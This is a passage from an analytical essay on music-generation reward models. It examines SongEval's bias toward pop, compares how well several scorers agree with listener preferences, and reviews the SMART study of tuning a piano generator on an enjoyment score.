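| Rock | 253 | 3.17 |
| Electronic | 106 | 3.03 |
| Hip-hop | 287 | 2.90 |
| Blues | 70 | 2.80 |
| Classical | 262 | 2.73 |
| Other | 101 | 2.65 |
| Jazz | 67 | 2.44 |

Yao and colleagues list fewer pop songs (459) and more jazz songs (133) in the same dataset than Zhang and colleagues do. Yao's group may have counted the genres requested in the prompts, while Zhang's may have counted the genres the songs sounded like. If so, generators often turned requests for other genres into something close to pop.

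The predictor gave similar scores to recordings outside its training data. In one collection of 50 tracks from each of ten genres, pop averaged around 3.5 and jazz less than 2.5. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small classifier to tell pop from everything else and used its output to measure how close each track was to pop. The rank correlation between this closeness and the SongEval score was 0.88 in one collection and 0.81 in another.

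The predictor's preference for pop partly matches people's judgments. The next table shows how often people chose pop over another genre, and how often the predictor did so on the same pairs before and after Zhang and colleagues retrained it.

| Pop against | Listeners | Original predictor | Retrained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip-hop | 83.2% | 82.4% | 79.8% |
| Classical | 67.5% | 80.7% | 84.3% |
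| Rock | 64.5% | 77.4% | 80.6% |
| Jazz | 46.2% | 61.5% | 46.2% |

Listeners also preferred pop to hip-hop, classical and rock, though the original predictor exaggerated the preference for pop over classical and rock. The predictor contradicted listeners only on jazz, and there may have been few jazz pairs.

The retraining cubed each song's error, so that a song with twice the error was penalised eight times as much, and added a penalty for differences between genres in average error. Agreement with listeners rose from 68.7% to 71.5%. It rose by 3.4 percentage points for pairs within a genre and by 2.2 for pairs from different genres, so much of the gain probably came from better learning in general.

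The retrained scores still had rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.62 with closeness to pop, and the exaggeration against classical and rock grew slightly, as the table shows. This makes sense because the new penalty makes errors more equal across genres but doesn't change the labels. A predictor that was equally accurate for every genre would still learn from this dataset's labels to score jazz at about 2.44.

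### Typicality, production or prejudice

Typicality is one possible reason for the high scores. Zhang and colleagues count 47% of SongEval's songs as pop, which is probably the style most listeners know best. Familiar patterns are easier to predict, so a preference for them would fit the fluency theory. But a genre's share of the data does not explain its rating, since country scored almost as high as pop with 106 songs and hip-hop scored much lower with 287. Country may have scored well because it resembles pop. Experimenters could test typicality by checking whether more predictable songs score higher within each genre.

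Production style is another possibility, since Zhang and colleagues found that genres with production closer to pop scored higher. Singing may matter even more. Yao and colleagues removed songs without singing from their dataset, so a predictor trained on it may treat missing vocals as a sign of failure. Much jazz and classical music is instrumental, which could lower its score whether or not it is hard to process. Comparing the scores of pop songs with and without their vocals, or of sung and instrumental jazz, would test this.

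The raters might also be biased against some genres, or the generators might be bad at them. Nearly all of SongEval's jazz is AI-generated. If that jazz is clumsy, a rating of 2.44 could be fair, and the mistake would then be applying what the predictor learned from poor jazz to good jazz.

A more decisive experiment would have listeners rate pop and jazz arrangements of the same song, with the same singer and equally good recording. If listeners liked both equally but the predictor scored the pop version higher, the fault would lie in what the predictor had learned. If listeners also preferred the pop version, experimenters could measure how surprising each arrangement was to see whether ease of processing explained the preference.

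### What accuracy leaves unexplained

In *MuseCritic*, Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared seven models on 733 pairs of songs from Music Arena, a collection of AI-generated songs with records of which song in each pair people preferred. Their own model, MuseCritic, writes a short review of a song before scoring it. The others included three recent music reward models (CMI-RM, SongBench and TuneJury) and Qwen3-Omni, a general model that can process sound.

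| Model | Agreed with the listener's choice |
|---|---|
| MuseCritic | 71.35% |
| CMI-RM | 71.21% |
| SongBench | 71.08% |
| SongEval | 70.80% |
| Audiobox Aesthetics | 68.49% |
| TuneJury | 67.53% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 53.75% |

The top four scores are too close to rank. MuseCritic beat SongEval by four pairs out of 733, or about 0.5 percentage points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

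Some of the remaining 29% or so reflects differences in taste between listeners. If 75% of people preferred the same song in each pair, and the data recorded one person's choice, even a model that always picked the more popular song would be right only 75% of the time. Without repeated judgements of the same pairs, we can't tell how much of the 29% is individual taste and how much is something the models have failed to learn.

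The accuracy figures also don't show which features the models use. Audiobox Aesthetics scores a song in separate ten-second pieces and averages the results, so it has no information about how a chorus returns or a theme develops. It still came within three points of the models built for complete songs. This suggests that most of what these models can predict is audible within ten seconds, such as the quality of the sound and the voice. A useful baseline would predict every choice from the generators' names alone. If that reached 68%, the scorers might have learned little more than which generators sound good.

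### Tuning a piano generator on enjoyment

As with images, optimising music for a reward model's score can show what raises that score. In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) trained a piano generator on Audiobox's enjoyment score. The generator writes symbols for notes, including their pitch, timing and loudness, which a separate program turns into sound. They used the group-relative method for 200 rounds, with eight pieces per prompt and a penalty for moving too far from the original generator.

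The researchers compared 1,000 pieces generated before training with 1,000 generated after it. The trained generator wrote more notes and more often played several at once. It left fewer beats empty, used a wider range of pitches with more low notes, and varied the loudness more while playing more softly overall. It also seemed to use more notes from outside the scale. Scores for production complexity rose too, although they weren't part of the reward.

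A preference for simplicity would have pushed most of these features the other way. But a piece with many notes can still be predictable, as with a steady pattern of broken chords, and Jonason and colleagues did not measure surprise. The generator's output is already symbolic, so they or others could run IDyOM on the two sets of pieces with little extra work.

Fourteen people from a computer science department rated 15 excerpts from each version, without knowing which was which. The trained version averaged 1.22 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.83. This interval is probably too narrow, because the published summary of the analysis accounts for differences between listeners but not between excerpts. The original generator sometimes produced very few notes or none, so some of the gain may have come from filling gaps. The researchers left out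 four prompts that had produced silence.

Longer training raised the score further but reduced variety. Jonason and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds, and in the most aggressive version they also removed the penalty. They then averaged the notes of 1,000 pieces on a grid of pitch and time. Varied pieces would have averaged to a blur, but distinct patterns appeared, which means many pieces had the same notes in the same places. Any reward can narrow output when optimized hard, so this doesn't show that the score measures fluency.

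The sound of the piano affected the enjoyment score about as much as anything in the notes did. When the researchers played the same ten pieces through five sets of piano samples, the average enjoyment score ranged from 5.35 to 6.60. The notes did not change, so their predictability can't explain the difference. Audiobox's production quality score can't explain it either, because the set with the lowest enjoyment score had a slightly higher quality score (7.82) than the set with the highest (7.70). The enjoyment score therefore depends on the character of the sound as well as on the notes, although some piano sounds may be easier to hear in ways that neither predictability nor the quality score captures.

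Silence is perfectly predictable, so a score based only on predictability would have put it first. Its enjoyment score was only 3.24, while 11 recordings of real piano music scored between 5.96 and 7.60. White noise, which is unpredictable from moment to moment, scored 2.37. These results rule out only the crudest version of the fluency explanation, since neither silence nor noise is music.

### Comparing scores with surprise and repetition

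The most direct test would compare a music reward model's scores with the surprise, uncertainty or repetition in the same pieces. Nobody appears to have published such a test, though the tools for it exist. *Estimating Musical Surprisal in Audio* (2025) describes a model that estimates surprise from recordings, without a written score. Its estimates fall when music repeats, and they predict electrical responses in listeners' brains. *MEX* (2026) is a benchmark suite for musical expectation.

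Experimenters could calculate surprise and uncertainty for a set of songs, then fit the same statistical model to the reward scores and to listeners' ratings. If a reward model measured only predictability, its scores should fall as surprise rises and have no other connection with liking. The experimenters would have to allow for error in the measure of surprise, as with fluency in pictures. In Gold and colleagues' preliminary work, the best version of IDyOM's surprise explained only 13% of the variation in listeners' ratings of how unexpected the melodies were, though some of the rest is inconsistency in those ratings.

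Repetition is simpler to test, because experimenters can loop a passage without changing its sound. Audiobox Aesthetics averages the scores of ten-second pieces, so repeating a ten-second clip for three minutes wouldn't change its score. Gold's listeners liked melodies less by the seventh hearing, and Audiobox cannot reproduce that decline. SongEval's predictor receives the whole song, and its score could rise or fall. Repeating a chorus might raise the score by making the song more memorable and its structure clearer. If the score kept rising after listeners had begun to tire of the chorus, SongEval would be giving higher scores for predictability beyond the point where people enjoy it.
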